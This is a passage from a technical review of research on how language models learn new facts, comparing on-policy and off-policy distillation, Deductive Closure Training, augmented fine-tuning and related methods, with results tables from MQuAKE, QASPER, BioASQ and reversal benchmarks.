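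In *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 4B on invented facts such as "Sne's coach is Cour", with eight facts at each of four answer lengths from 4 to 32 tokens. With off-policy distillation, the model learned answers of every length quickly. With on-policy distillation, it learned the 4-token answers first, then the 8-token and 16-token ones, and it still scored lowest on the 32-token answers after 200 passes through the data. The test repeated the training questions and required exact answers, so it measured recall but not whether the model could answer paraphrased questions, infer consequences or keep its older abilities.

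The same researchers found a similar pattern in mathematics. On-policy distillation worked better than off-policy on problems the student already solved more than 60% of the time. On problems it had failed in all 128 attempts, the student learned a good deal from off-policy distillation and very little from on-policy distillation.

Hao and colleagues also show that a higher score after on-policy distillation does not prove that the student learned the information in the teacher's prompt. Distillation raised a Qwen3 model's average on three mathematics competitions by 10.6 points when the teacher's prompt contained correct solutions, and by 17.5 points when it instead contained an instruction to reason briefly.

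### When the teacher also has the answer

To test whether a model could learn new facts, Shenfeld and colleagues used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which were too recent to be in Qwen 2.5 7B's training data. GPT-5 wrote questions and answers from the articles. The student answered each question without the article, while the teacher had the article and GPT-5's answer in its prompt. The teacher's weights were a moving average of the student's, because a fixed teacher gave worse results and a teacher identical to the current student made training unstable.

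Their theory uses reverse KL, but they found that forward KL worked best in practice, and they computed the loss over the whole vocabulary. This let their students train on their own text without the vanishing gradients of reverse KL.

| Method | All details correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0% | 0% |
| Continued pretraining on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on GPT-5's questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
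| On-policy distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Correct article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

Indirect questions depend on the new facts without naming the event, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid in 2025. Answering this takes more than recognizing a paraphrase, because the model has to recall the countries from a mention of aid and may have to combine several articles. It may not require inference, though, since an article may state outright that a country received aid, and GPT-5's questions may have covered that fact. Fine-tuning on GPT-5's questions already raised the score to 80%, and distillation added another 18 points.

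The result also depended on the teacher's prompt. When the prompt contained both the article and an answer from a stronger model, the student reached 89% strict accuracy, the share of answers with every detail correct. With the article alone, it reached 75%, and with the answer alone, less than that. Ordinary fine-tuning on the answers reached 80%, so on-policy distillation did better here only when the teacher had both.

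Shenfeld and colleagues compared on-policy and off-policy distillation from the same teacher, and on-policy distillation worked better. But the task was tool use, which the untrained student already got right 42% of the time. Their experiments on forgetting also involved teaching skills, so they do not show how learning the disaster facts affected the model's other abilities.

On-policy training took about 2.5 times as much computation as fine-tuning and four times as long. Students sometimes began answers with phrases like "Based on the text...", imitating a teacher that had been given a text, until the researchers left the first few tokens out of the loss. The method also needs a model that uses its prompt well. On science questions, it did worse than fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but four points better at 7 billion and seven points better at 14 billion.

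### The same contest with documents

*Adaptive-Policy Distillation* compares the two kinds of training on facts, using a teacher given only the document and the question. The documents are 20 language-processing papers from the QASPER dataset and 20 biomedical articles linked to the BioASQ dataset. For each document, a large Qwen3 model wrote roughly 600 to 1,300 training questions, and the original model answered them with the document in its prompt. A separate student then trained on each document and answered about 100 new questions without the document.

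The QASPER score measures word overlap with the correct answer. For BioASQ, the model lists up to five answers and scores 1 if the first is correct, 1/2 if the second is, and so on.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, QASPER | Llama 3.1 8B, BioASQ | Qwen3 8B, QASPER | Qwen3 8B, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.148 | 0.151 | 0.157 | 0.151 |
| On-policy, reverse KL | 0.390 | 0.324 | 0.302 | 0.276 |
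| Off-policy, forward KL | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.409 | 0.391 |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | 0.485 | 0.446 | 0.373 | 0.373 |
| Per-token gate | 0.558 | 0.486 | 0.442 | 0.426 |
| Document in the prompt | 0.764 | 0.748 | 0.701 | 0.713 |

On-policy distillation came last among these training methods in all four columns. However, the on-policy and off-policy runs differed in both the training text and the direction of the divergence. A further experiment with Llama on BioASQ varied these two factors one at a time, with the teacher writing new answers throughout training.

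| Who writes the text | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.324 | 0.450 |
| Teacher | 0.310 | 0.464 |

Switching from reverse to forward KL raised the score by at least 0.126, while changing who wrote the text made a difference of only 0.014. On-policy training with forward KL also scored higher than off-policy training on a fixed set of teacher answers (0.399). Most of the on-policy method's deficit therefore came from reverse KL. This agrees with Tang and Yang's result and with Shenfeld and colleagues' choice of forward KL.

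The scores also depend on when training stops. On-policy distillation was still improving between 10 and 15 passes through the data, while fine-tuning had stopped improving. Starting on-policy training from a fine-tuned student raised its scores by 0.084 to 0.131. The argument about rare names predicts this gain, because a fine-tuned student sometimes writes the right answer and can then learn from its own text.

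The gated method moves between the two objectives at every token. It first measures the forward KL divergence κ between teacher and student, and then computes a gate

g = 1 − e^(−κ/τ),

where τ is a constant that sets how easily the gate opens. The next token comes from a mixture that gives the teacher's distribution weight g and the student's weight 1 − g. The loss at that position uses the same weights for forward and reverse KL. With τ = 0.3, a small disagreement of κ = 0.1 gives g ≈ 0.28, while κ = 2 gives g above 0.99. The gate therefore opens widely at an unfamiliar name. As the student learns the name, κ falls and training becomes on-policy again.

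A small contribution from the teacher was enough for most of the gain. With τ = 10, the teacher supplied only 2–3% of the probability in the mixture, but Llama's BioASQ score rose from 0.324 to 0.444. A constant gate of 0.25 at every token used about ten times as much of the teacher's probability and scored almost the same, 0.445, so where the teacher contributes matters more than how often.

These tests use new questions about a document, but the researchers kept only questions whose answers occur in it. The scores show that students could recall what they had learned when asked in new words, but the tests did not measure whether students could infer facts that the document does not state.

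### What the models forgot

Models that learn new facts through on-policy training do not consistently forget less than models trained in other ways. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* tested the trained models on six benchmarks of other abilities, including mathematics, programming and following instructions. After training on the QASPER papers, Llama's average fell from 0.517 to 0.402 with on-policy distillation, 0.400 with off-policy distillation, 0.415 with the gated method and 0.444 with ordinary fine-tuning. Qwen3 lost much less with every method, and the differences between methods were small.

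*MixSD* (2026) focuses on forgetting. Before training starts, the original model writes the training answers. At each token, its prompt includes the correct answer with probability 1 − λ. The method discards any answer that is still wrong after ten retries. The resulting text contains the new fact, surrounded by words the model would have used anyway. The student then trains on this text by ordinary fine-tuning.

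The main experiments teach Qwen3 models facts about an invented world. In the table below, "recall" is accuracy on the training facts, and "other" is the average score on five benchmarks of mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

| Method | 1.7B recall | 1.7B other | 4B recall | 4B other | 8B recall | 8B other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0% | 56.5% | 0% | 82.6% | 0% | 72.2% |
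| Fine-tuning | 99% | 14.3% | 100% | 43.2% | 100% | 46.1% |
| On-policy, forward KL | 99% | 5.1% | 100% | 60.6% | 99% | 61.8% |
| MixSD, λ = 0.3 | 100% | 39.9% | 94% | 74.3% | 99% | 70.0% |

On-policy distillation taught the models nearly all the facts, as expected with forward KL and short answers. It preserved their other abilities better than fine-tuning did in the two larger models, but worse in the smallest. MixSD preserved them better at every size.

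With λ = 0, the model writes every token with the answer in its prompt, so the text is off-policy but in the model's own style. At all three model sizes, training on this text preserved more of the other abilities than on-policy distillation did, with 76.4% against 60.6% for the 4-billion-parameter model. The loss also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the text. But it suggests that much of the forgetting under fine-tuning comes from unfamiliar wording, which text written by the model can avoid even when it is off-policy.

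After fine-tuning on the facts, the smallest model answered an arithmetic question with "Ormavel Valley", an invented place from its training data. When it had trained on a larger set of such facts, about half of its wrong answers on a general-knowledge test contained invented names. With MixSD, at most 3.4% of its wrong answers did.

*MixSD* also uses edited facts from MQuAKE, but without that benchmark's chained questions. With λ = 0.3, the 8-billion-parameter model recalled 99% of 100 edited facts and averaged 70.0% on tests of other abilities. Fine-tuning reached 100% recall but averaged 39.4% on the other tests, while MEMIT reached 70% recall and averaged 71.4%. The recall test covers only the edited facts themselves, so these results don't measure propagation.

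How far the weights moved predicted forgetting poorly in these experiments, with correlations between 0.02 and 0.34 depending on model size. A measure of whether the changes fell on sensitive weights, where a small change alters many predictions, predicted it better, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.82. This suggests that keeping the off-policy text and controlling which weights it changes might also reduce forgetting.

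Wu, Zhang and Raghunathan (2026), in *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning*, do this by merging models. They fine-tune an earlier version of the model, from before post-training, and add the resulting change to the finished model:

θ_new = θ_post + λ · M(θ_donor, tuned − θ_donor).

Here θ is a model's weights, the donor is the earlier version, λ scales the weight change, and M removes the most sensitive parts of that change. The reasoning is that post-training makes a model more likely to route new material through the weights that support its existing skills. The earlier version does this less, so the change learned on it interferes less with those skills.

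In one experiment, Qwen3 1.7B was taught 1,125 facts about 200 invented entities, with eight phrasings of each fact, and tested on phrasings it had not seen. With merging, the model learned nearly all the facts, and its score on three mathematics competitions stayed at or above its original level. Fine-tuning taught the facts equally well but lowered the mathematics score. On-policy distillation preserved the mathematics score but taught fewer facts, and the model again learned far fewer facts with reverse KL than with forward KL.

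Wu and colleagues mixed 1,533 worked mathematics solutions into the training data for every method, so the mathematics score reflects both preserved ability and new practice, though the comparison between methods is still fair. They tested the facts only with paraphrases, so their results show that off-policy text can teach facts with little forgetting, but not that the facts propagate.

### Supplying the answer in reinforcement learning

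In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. This fails for an unknown fact, because if every answer is wrong, every reward is equal and there is nothing to learn from. Hou, An and colleagues (2026), in *From Memorization to Absorption*, address this by adding a correct answer to the group. Their method, GRIN, has three stages:

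1. The model extracts simple questions and answers from each sentence of the documents, and fine-tunes on them.
2. With a whole document in its prompt, the original model writes more varied questions and their answers.
3. The model trains on these by reinforcement learning, with the prepared answer in the group alongside its own attempts.

Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Suppose the model makes seven attempts, all wrong with reward 0, and the supplied answer has reward 1. The average is 1/8, so the supplied answer has an advantage of 7/8 and each wrong attempt has −1/8. Once all seven attempts are correct, every advantage is zero and the supplied answer no longer has any effect.

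The advantage alone isn't enough to teach an unlikely answer. Earlier methods of this kind multiply the supplied answer's effect by a factor that depends on its probability under the student, so the effect vanishes for a name with very low probability, much as it does with reverse KL. GRIN removes this factor and trains directly on the supplied answer, using the advantage to set the strength of the update.

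Hou and colleagues test whether a model can infer some consequences of new facts. One of their examples describes a marine biologist, Aurelius Vance, who was born in 1962 and became director of an institute in 2008. A recall question asks for his nationality, and a multi-part question asks for his nationality and profession. An inference question asks how old he was when he became director. The answer, 46, is not in the example text, so the model has to recall both dates and subtract.

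GRIN was tested on two sets of documents. BLANK has 776 documents with information that Qwen3 4B did not know, and COUNTER has 252 that contradict what it believed. The COUNTER tests also check whether the old belief reappears in any of several sampled answers. This measures how completely the new fact has replaced the old one, not whether the model has kept its other abilities. In the reported results, GRIN did about as well as fine-tuning and earlier mixed methods on single facts, and substantially better on inference questions and questions with several parts.

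They attribute this to reinforcement learning, but the second stage may also contribute. Its questions come from whole documents and often connect several facts, while those in the first stage come from single sentences. If one of the second-stage questions is how old Vance was at his appointment, the model can learn the supplied answer, 46, without doing the subtraction.

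## Training on implications the model deduces for itself

In the second stage of GRIN, a model works out answers with the document in its prompt and then trains on them. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) had earlier introduced a method based entirely on this step. In Deductive Closure Training (DCT), a model lists what follows from a statement and is then fine-tuned on the list as ordinary training text.

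### What closure asks of a model

The deductive closure of a set of statements is the set together with everything that follows from it. Logicians write Cn(A) for the consequences of a set A and call A closed if A = Cn(A). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) calls treating beliefs as a closed set an unrealistic but useful idealisation, since only a perfect reasoner would believe everything that follows from their beliefs. It also gives Isaac Levi's interpretation, in which a closed set contains what a person is committed to believing, whether or not they believe it.

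Akyürek and colleagues restate the idea in terms of probabilities. A model is coherent if no two statements to which it gives high probability contradict each other. It is complete if, whenever it gives high probability to P and P implies Q, it also gives high probability to Q. A model that learns "A is B" but cannot produce "B is A" is incomplete.

Completeness is harder to demand when a conclusion needs several premises. If P alone implies Q, then Q is at least as probable as P. But if a conclusion needs two independent premises with probability 0.9 each, they guarantee it a probability of only 0.81. Alspector-Kelly illustrates this in *Epistemic Closure* with a lottery in which each ticket will very probably lose, but it may be very improbable that they all will. Multi-hop questions also depend on several premises, so doubts about the individual facts add up.

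### From a seed statement to training text

DCT starts from a seed statement, which can come from a trusted source, from a user or from the model itself.

1. The model receives the seed and a few worked examples, and writes implications of the seed and statements that contradict it.
2. In an optional double-check, the model looks at each pair again, discusses whether the seed really implies or contradicts the other statement, and gives a verdict. The procedure discards pairs that fail.
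3. The model labels each statement, including the seed, as true or false on its own. The procedure records the probability of each label.
4. The procedure chooses the most probable set of labels that contains no logical conflict.
5. The model trains on the statements labelled true.

For tests of fact-checking, statements labelled false are also useful, as examples of claims to which the right response is "false".

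Let t₀ be the truth value of the seed, t_j that of statement r_j, and T a full set of truth values. The choice in step 4 is

T* = argmax_T c(T) · ∏_j p(t_j | r_j),

c(T) = ∏_{implications} 1[t₀ → t_j] · ∏_{contradictions} 1[t₀ → ¬t_j].

The first product runs over all the statements, with the seed as r₀. Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so c(T) rules out any set of labels in which the seed is true and either an implication is false or a contradiction is true.

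Suppose the seed is "Charlie Chaplin lived from 1889 to 1977", and the model gives it a 0.9 probability of being true. It gives 0.4 to the implication "Chaplin lived past the age of 80" and 0.3 to the contradiction "Chaplin was alive in 2001". Each of the three statements can be labeled true or false, so there are eight possible sets of labels.

| Seed | Implication | Contradiction | Probability | Consistent? |
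|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | 0.108 | No |
| True | True | False | 0.252 | Yes |
| True | False | True | 0.162 | No |
| True | False | False | 0.378 | No |
| False | True | True | 0.012 | Yes |
| False | True | False | 0.028 | Yes |
| False | False | True | 0.018 | Yes |
| False | False | False | 0.042 | Yes |

Judging each statement separately would select the fourth row, in which Chaplin died in 1977 but did not reach 80. The best consistent row is the second, so the model trains on an implication that it had rated more likely false than true.

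If the model had given the seed a probability of only 0.55, the second row would have a probability of 0.154 and the last row 0.189, so the seed would come out false. A seed with a probability below 0.5 always comes out false, however plausible its implications are, because a false seed places no restriction on the other statements and each can take its more likely value.

### When the seed is a new fact

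To teach a model a new fact, Akyürek and colleagues fix t₀ = 1. The only consistent set of labels then marks every implication true and every contradiction false. The probabilities from step 3 no longer affect the result. This is necessary because the model would rate many new facts as false, but it also means the probabilities can't help filter out bad implications. Only checking whether the seed implies each one can keep those out of the training text.

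In the logic of belief revision, the rule that new information must always be accepted is called Success, and it is the most disputed of the basic rules. Revision also removes old beliefs that conflict with the new one. DCT does not do this directly. It trains on the new fact and its implications but leaves out the contradictions, so any weakening of the old answer has to come from learning the new one.

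Akyürek and colleagues also prove that training with a simplified form of DCT leaves the right answer to a related question at least as probable as before if two conditions hold. The answer in a seed must be correct with probability at least p*, and putting a correct seed in the prompt must multiply the probability of the right answer by at least 1/p* on average. If seeds are correct 80% of the time, for example, that factor is 1.25, which would raise a probability of 0.40 to 0.50. If a seed is certain to be correct, p* = 1, and it's enough that the seed in the prompt does not make the right answer less likely on average.

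The proof assumes unlimited generated text and training to convergence. It applies only to questions that the model generates, so it guarantees nothing about consequences that never appear in the training text.

### Recalling related facts first

For MQuAKE, Akyürek and colleagues wrote two prompts, both using the invented claim that Stephen Hawking was born and raised in Russia. The first instructs the model to list five implications directly. The second instructs it to produce what they call correlative implications, by listing five related facts, such as that Moscow is the capital of Russia, and then combining them with the claim. One result is "The capital of Stephen Hawking's home country is Moscow." The model turns each implication into a question and answer, and is trained on these pairs with LoRA.

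This matters for multi-hop questions because the model combines the facts before training, when both are written out in its prompt, so training only has to store the result. After ordinary fine-tuning on the claim about Hawking, the model has to retrieve both Russia and Moscow from its weights and connect them while answering.

The example in the prompt links a person to a country, and the country to its language, capital and head of state. MQuAKE's questions have the same form, so the generated text, like Dong and colleagues' derived facts, may already contain some of the tested answers.

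Akyürek and colleagues examined samples of the generated text by hand.

| Share of generated statements | Direct implications | Correlative implications |
|---|---|---|
| Follow strictly from the edit | 30% | 36% |
| Plausible given the edit | 78% | 69% |
| Add information from the model's own knowledge | 24% | 33% |

Recalling related facts brought in more outside knowledge but also produced more implausible statements. In one case, the edit linked the basketball player Chauncey Billups to pesäpallo, a Finnish ball game. The model recalled that pesäpallo is popular in Finland and concluded that Billups was born there. The conclusion doesn't follow, but a model trained on it would learn it as fact.

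### Results on MQuAKE

All the methods used Llama 2 7B. MeLLo, which Zhong and colleagues proposed along with MQuAKE, leaves the weights unchanged and stores the edits as sentences in a separate memory. The model splits a question into simpler ones and answers each in turn. After each answer, a search tool finds the most similar stored edit, and the model changes its answer if the two conflict.

The table gives accuracy on multi-hop questions in percent, with standard errors over three runs. There was only one run with 1,000 edits.

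| Method | 10 edits | 20 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the edits | 0.7 ± 1.5 | 9.0 ± 5.4 | 5.5 ± 1.8 | 6.7 ± 1.2 | 4.1 |
| Fine-tuning on continuations | 4.4 ± 2.9 | 4.4 ± 2.0 | 3.1 ± 1.2 | 3.6 ± 1.2 | 3.3 |
| MEMIT | 11.1 ± 2.9 | 11.7 ± 5.1 | 6.0 ± 0.7 | 1.1 ± 0.6 | 0.6 |
| MeLLo | 15.3 ± 4.4 | 18.3 ± 3.5 | 12.0 ± 1.0 | 12.1 ± 0.7 | 11.4 |
| DCT, direct implications | 20.0 ± 6.7 | 20.5 ± 6.1 | 14.0 ± 5.2 | 10.7 ± 1.9 | 8.1 |
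| DCT, correlative implications | 41.7 ± 5.0 | 29.4 ± 6.8 | 25.6 ± 3.8 | 14.2 ± 1.2 | 12.3 |
| DCT, both kinds | 30.0 ± 6.7 | 35.6 ± 4.8 | 15.6 ± 7.3 | 18.9 ± 2.1 | 15.4 |

With ten edits, training on correlative implications scored 26 points above MeLLo and 41 points above fine-tuning on the edits, and both gaps are several times the standard errors. The comparisons among the DCT variants are much less certain because a run with ten edits has only about 30 test questions, three per edit. Correlative implications alone did not differ significantly from both kinds together. Akyürek and colleagues write that combining the two kinds improves the average, but correlative implications alone average 24.6% over the five columns and the combination averages 23.1%. The combination did score higher with 100 and 1,000 edits.

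Performance clearly falls with more edits, despite the noise. Correlative implications dropped from 41.7% to 12.3%, and the best variant at 1,000 edits reached only 15.4%, four points above MeLLo. One possible cause is limited capacity, since the main experiments all used small LoRA matrices (rank 8) and Akyürek and colleagues did not try larger ones for more edits. Another is that the generated facts interfere with each other.

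Errors in the benchmark explain part of the fall. In *MQuAKE-Remastered*, a different group, Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025), audited the benchmark for items whose expected answer conflicts with an edit made for another item. In the 3,000-item set that most studies use, they found 14 such items in a sample of 100 and 265 in a sample of 1,000. If a similar share affected the DCT test and the model failed all of those items, leaving them out would raise its score from 15.4% to only about 21%, so most of the fall would remain.

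The audit also found 672 items in which all three wordings of the question leave out a link. One is about Albert Mohler's religion when it should be about his employer's. The missing links lower scores regardless of the number of edits. MQuAKE's creators removed the conflicts between edits in September 2024, a month after the DCT paper appeared.

The baselines may also do better in other settings. In the original MQuAKE experiments, which asked GPT-J to write out its steps, MEMIT's score fell only from 11.8% with one edited item to 7.9% with 1,000. Its near-zero score here may therefore partly reflect how the researchers set it up for Llama. MeLLo's score depends heavily on how well the model follows its prompts. With 1,000 edited items, it scored 15.6% using GPT-J and 31.8% using GPT-3.5.

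These scores are for a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, and current models do much better on parts of the benchmark. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) reports that, after plain fine-tuning, models now answer 81–89% of two-step questions correctly on the repaired data if the edited fact is the last step. The answer is then the new object, which fine-tuning trains the model to produce. If an unedited fact follows the edited one, accuracy is about 30%. Correlative implications were designed for this second kind of question, as in the Hawking example.

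### What the continuations baseline tested

Akyürek and colleagues introduce the continuations baseline as context distillation, but their appendix describes ordinary fine-tuning on continuations of the edit. The model trained with the edit in its prompt, without a KL loss or a teacher's distribution to match. They also tried the version with distillation and report that it did worse on MQuAKE, but they do not give its score.

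The 4.4% in the table is therefore the score of a fine-tuning baseline like the one Padmanabhan and colleagues compared with context distillation, not the score of context distillation itself. The remark in the appendix suggests that distillation on continuations also fails on these questions. This is plausible, since a continuation of "Hawking was born in Russia" may never mention Moscow, and distillation was also less reliable than other methods at teaching false facts on CounterFact. But the remark is weak evidence because it includes neither a number nor the training settings.

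### Reversed facts

Akyürek and colleagues also tested DCT on the reversal benchmark, using the general prompt from their fact-checking experiments, which contains no reversed example. "Same" in the table means the question follows the order used in training.

| Training facts | Method | Same | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child to parent | Fine-tuning | 95.3% | 2.2% |
| | Continuations | 57.3% | 7.1% |
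| | DCT | 87.9% | 48.3% |
| Person to description | Fine-tuning | 83.7% | 3.7% |
| | Continuations | 54.3% | 27.0% |
| | DCT | 81.3% | 10.7% |
| Description to person | Fine-tuning | 99.7% | 3.0% |
| | Continuations | 99.3% | 1.0% |
| | DCT | 99.7% | 15.7% |

The child-to-parent facts concern real people. For example, a model is trained on the fact that Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence, then asked to name Karen's child. DCT raised accuracy on these questions from 2.2% to 48.3%, a much larger gain than on the other two sets.

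The generated implications included reversals of 22% of the child-to-parent facts, 43% of the description-first facts and 6% of the person-first facts. Most other implications were paraphrases or trivial statements, such as "Jennifer Lawrence has a mother". The gains do not closely match these shares. Accuracy on the description-first facts reached only 15.7%, possibly because the reversed question asks for the whole description and the scoring requires an exact match.

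The 6% figure helps explain the one case in which continuations did better, at 27.0% against 10.7%. When a fact begins with a person's name, the model's implications nearly always begin with the name too, so the training text rarely contains the order the test requires. Continuations may have mentioned the description before the name more often, but Akyürek and colleagues do not report whether they did. Accuracy in the original order was lower with continuations, at 54.3% compared with 81.3% for DCT.

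### When the implications are wrong

A model that writes its own training text can train on its own mistakes. Akyürek and colleagues measured the effect of their two safeguards on CREAK, a set of true and false claims about well-known people and things. They used three sources of seeds: claims from the model itself, the true claims among 20 labelled examples from the training set, and statements the model wrote on the topics of the test claims without seeing the correct labels.

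| Seeds | Training text | Generated statements | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own | None (prompting only) | 0 | 71.7% |
| | Implications and contradictions, no consistency step | 586 | 77.5% |
| | With the consistency step | 586 | 83.5% |
| | With the double-check as well | 313 | 83.7% |
| Labelled claims | Labelled claims only | 0 | 77.2% |
| | With implications and contradictions | 40 | 80.6% |
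| | With the double-check as well | 14 | 81.7% |
| Topics of the test claims | Related statements only | 6,026 | 84.5% |
| | With implications and contradictions | 28,711 | 80.3% |
| | With the double-check as well | 14,342 | 85.5% |

The consistency step added six points when the model wrote its own seeds, though the standard errors were about three points. That gain does not carry over to new facts, because the probabilities no longer matter once the seed is fixed as true.

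The double-check can still help with new facts. It made little difference in the first two groups. In the third, adding unchecked implications and contradictions lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, and checking them more than reversed the drop. The standard errors in this group were at most half a point, so this is the clearest evidence that bad implications reduce accuracy.

The double-check also removes many valid statements. Of 100 generated statements that Akyürek and colleagues examined, 74 were valid. The check removed 47 of the valid statements and 20 of the 26 invalid ones, leaving 33, of which 27 were valid. When the goal is to teach a new fact, the model may never learn the consequences that the check removes. The paper lists no double-check for the MQuAKE runs, although nearly a third of the correlative implications were implausible.

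### Later versions of the idea

DCT derives only one layer of consequences. In *Position* (2026), Pres, Li and colleagues, including DCT's senior author Jacob Andreas, compare DCT to a single round of posterior regularisation. This finds the probability distribution closest to the model's own that satisfies a set of consistency rules, then moves the model towards it. They write that factual inconsistency is still common in current models, and propose training directly on how answers to related questions fit together.

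Other researchers also used generated implications but changed how the model learns to write them. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train the model to write more useful training text. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) reuses that paper's prompt unchanged and trains on each passage along with up to 30 sequences generated for it.

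## A controlled test of adding in-context inferences to the training data

A model's score on MQuAKE depends both on what it infers from an edit and on its older knowledge, such as Russia's capital in the Hawking example. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, by a team at Google DeepMind and Stanford led by Andrew Lampinen, avoids this problem by using mostly invented words. No pretraining document contains the claim that trillips are taller than zax, so a model that reliably gets this right must have learned it in the experiment. The team tested the model before any training in the experiment, and it scored near chance on the three simpler datasets.

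### Four sets of invented facts

| Dataset | Size | A fact of this kind | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense comparisons | 100 comparisons | Trillips are taller than zax | Zax are shorter than trillips |
| Syllogisms | 69 examples | All glon are yomp, and all troff are glon | All troff are yomp |
| Fictional celebrities | 3,600 examples | Daphne Barrington directed a certain film | The film's director is Daphne Barrington |
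| Category hierarchy | 110 categories in 2,200 short documents | Birds include eagles | Eagles are a type of bird |

The syllogism in the table appears in VentureBeat's *fine tuning vs in context learning*, a news article about the study. The celebrities come from the original reversal experiment by Berglund and colleagues, so the people are invented but the other words are ordinary English.

The hierarchy is closer to a real body of knowledge. It copies the structure of real categories and their properties, but invented words replace the real ones, so the model never sees "bird" or "eagle". Each fact is connected to many others, as it would be in an encyclopedia. Multiple-choice questions with four options test four things:

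- rephrasings of trained facts that keep their direction
- reversals
- syllogisms, which combine two facts
- held-out categories, for which the training text gives only the parent category

In the last case, a model might learn nothing about eagles except that they are birds. It then has to infer that eagles have wings from what it has learned about birds.

### Three ways to supply the facts

The team compared three conditions, using the same facts and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, in each. In the first, the model had all or a large part of the dataset in its prompt while it answered the test questions. In the second, the team fine-tuned the model on the dataset. In the third, which the study calls augmented fine-tuning, a model first wrote inferences from the dataset, and the team then fine-tuned on both the original text and the inferences. Augmented fine-tuning resembles DCT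 with the seed fixed as true, but the model writes only consequences and rephrasings, with no contradictions or truth labels.

The inferences come from two kinds of prompt. In local augmentation, the model is given one sentence at a time and prompted to write rephrasings and anything else that follows from that sentence alone. The prompt includes two worked examples, one of which turns "trillips are taller than zax" into three new sentences, including "zax are shorter than trillips". The model is also instructed to rely only on logic and language, whether or not the things mentioned exist.

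Global augmentation puts the full training set in the prompt, picks out one document, and asks the model to link it to the others and state every consequence it can. If one document says that all glon are yomp and another says that all troff are glon, global augmentation can produce "all troff are yomp", but local augmentation cannot, because neither sentence implies it alone.

On the hierarchy, every kind of augmentation the team tried improved on plain fine-tuning. Global augmentation generally did best, but the differences were not large and varied with the type of question. The main results come from using local and global augmentation together.

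The team also reports that splitting documents into separate training examples improved fine-tuning considerably, even after allowing for the size of the dataset and the number of training steps. Documents in the celebrity and hierarchy datasets contain several sentences. Independent splitting, which the team used in most experiments, makes each sentence a separate training example. Cumulative splitting also makes each sentence a separate target, but keeps the sentences before it in the context. Both methods turn a document of n sentences into n examples.

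On the hierarchy, splitting consistently helped with augmented data but sometimes hurt without augmentation. An augmented document states the same fact in several ways, so the model can predict the later versions from the earlier ones, a problem that also weakened Padmanabhan and colleagues' fine-tuning baseline. Splitting likely helped because it removes the earlier versions from the context.

Splitting hurt the plain baseline on the hierarchy, so the main comparison splits only the augmented data. This tests augmentation against the stronger version of the baseline, but the two conditions then differ in splitting as well as in the added inferences. In a separate comparison, the team split the data in both conditions, and augmentation still gave a significant improvement.

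### Results by type of consequence

| Test | Plain fine-tuning | Dataset in the prompt | Augmented fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities, reversed | Near zero | Near ceiling | Near ceiling |
| Nonsense comparisons, reversed | Lowest | Higher | Highest |
| Syllogisms | Above chance | Much higher | Highest overall |
| Hierarchy, reversed | Above chance | Much higher | Much higher |
| Hierarchy, held-out categories | Low | Barely higher | Still low |

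The contrast was greatest for the celebrities. In a 2026 Stanford lecture, Lampinen said accuracy on reversals was 99% with the dataset in the prompt, according to the summary in Recall's *Stanford CS25* (2026). Augmented fine-tuning did about as well without the dataset in the prompt.

Plain fine-tuning scored near zero on the celebrities, which is below chance. Whatever the description, the fine-tuned model always preferred names that had come at the end of training sentences, and those names were wrong answers in this test. The score therefore reflects this bias as well as missing knowledge. The probabilities Berglund and colleagues measured are better evidence that the reversed fact is missing.

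Having the dataset in the prompt helped less with the nonsense comparisons. The team suspected that the invented words were the cause. When they replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, accuracy with the dataset in the prompt fell substantially. So nonsense words, which stop a model from relying on pretraining knowledge, also make it harder for the model to use a long prompt. Fine-tuning may make the words more familiar, which could explain part of augmented fine-tuning's lead over the prompt. If so, the study also understates how much better the prompt is than plain fine-tuning.

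High scores on reversals after augmentation are weak evidence that the fine-tuned model can reverse a fact itself. The local prompt includes a comparison and its reversal as a worked example, which steers the model towards writing the sentences that the test covers. Lampinen reported in the lecture that augmenting one dataset did not improve inferences from another. This is what one would expect if the model learns the particular consequences in the text rather than a general ability to derive them.

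Plain fine-tuning had some success on syllogisms, perhaps because word association is enough for certain forms. A model trained on "all X include Y" and "all Y include Z" may come to favour "all X include Z" just because it associates the words. But association can also lead to conclusions that do not follow. For example, some birds are pets and some pets are cats, but it does not follow that some birds are cats. Most forms of syllogism need more than association, and the model did much better on them when the premises were in its prompt.

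Augmented fine-tuning did better still, although a model reasoning from a prompt wrote its training text. Lampinen's explanation is that a model answering a test question has one chance to find the right chain of statements. When it generates training text, it writes many lines of reasoning, so the right chain is more likely to appear in at least one of them. The inferences make some of the information in the dataset much easier to retrieve, though they add nothing new to it.

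On the hierarchy, putting the data in the prompt helped a little with rephrasings and much more with reversals and syllogisms. Augmented fine-tuning did better than plain fine-tuning and, in many cases, better than putting the data in the prompt.

Held-out categories remained hard in all three conditions. The training text links such a category to its properties only through its parent, so the model has few other associations to draw on. This can be only part of the explanation, because the model did hardly any better with the data in its prompt. Augmentation depends on inferences the model makes from its prompt, so it probably cannot help much with a kind of inference the model rarely makes there.

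### Reversals through association

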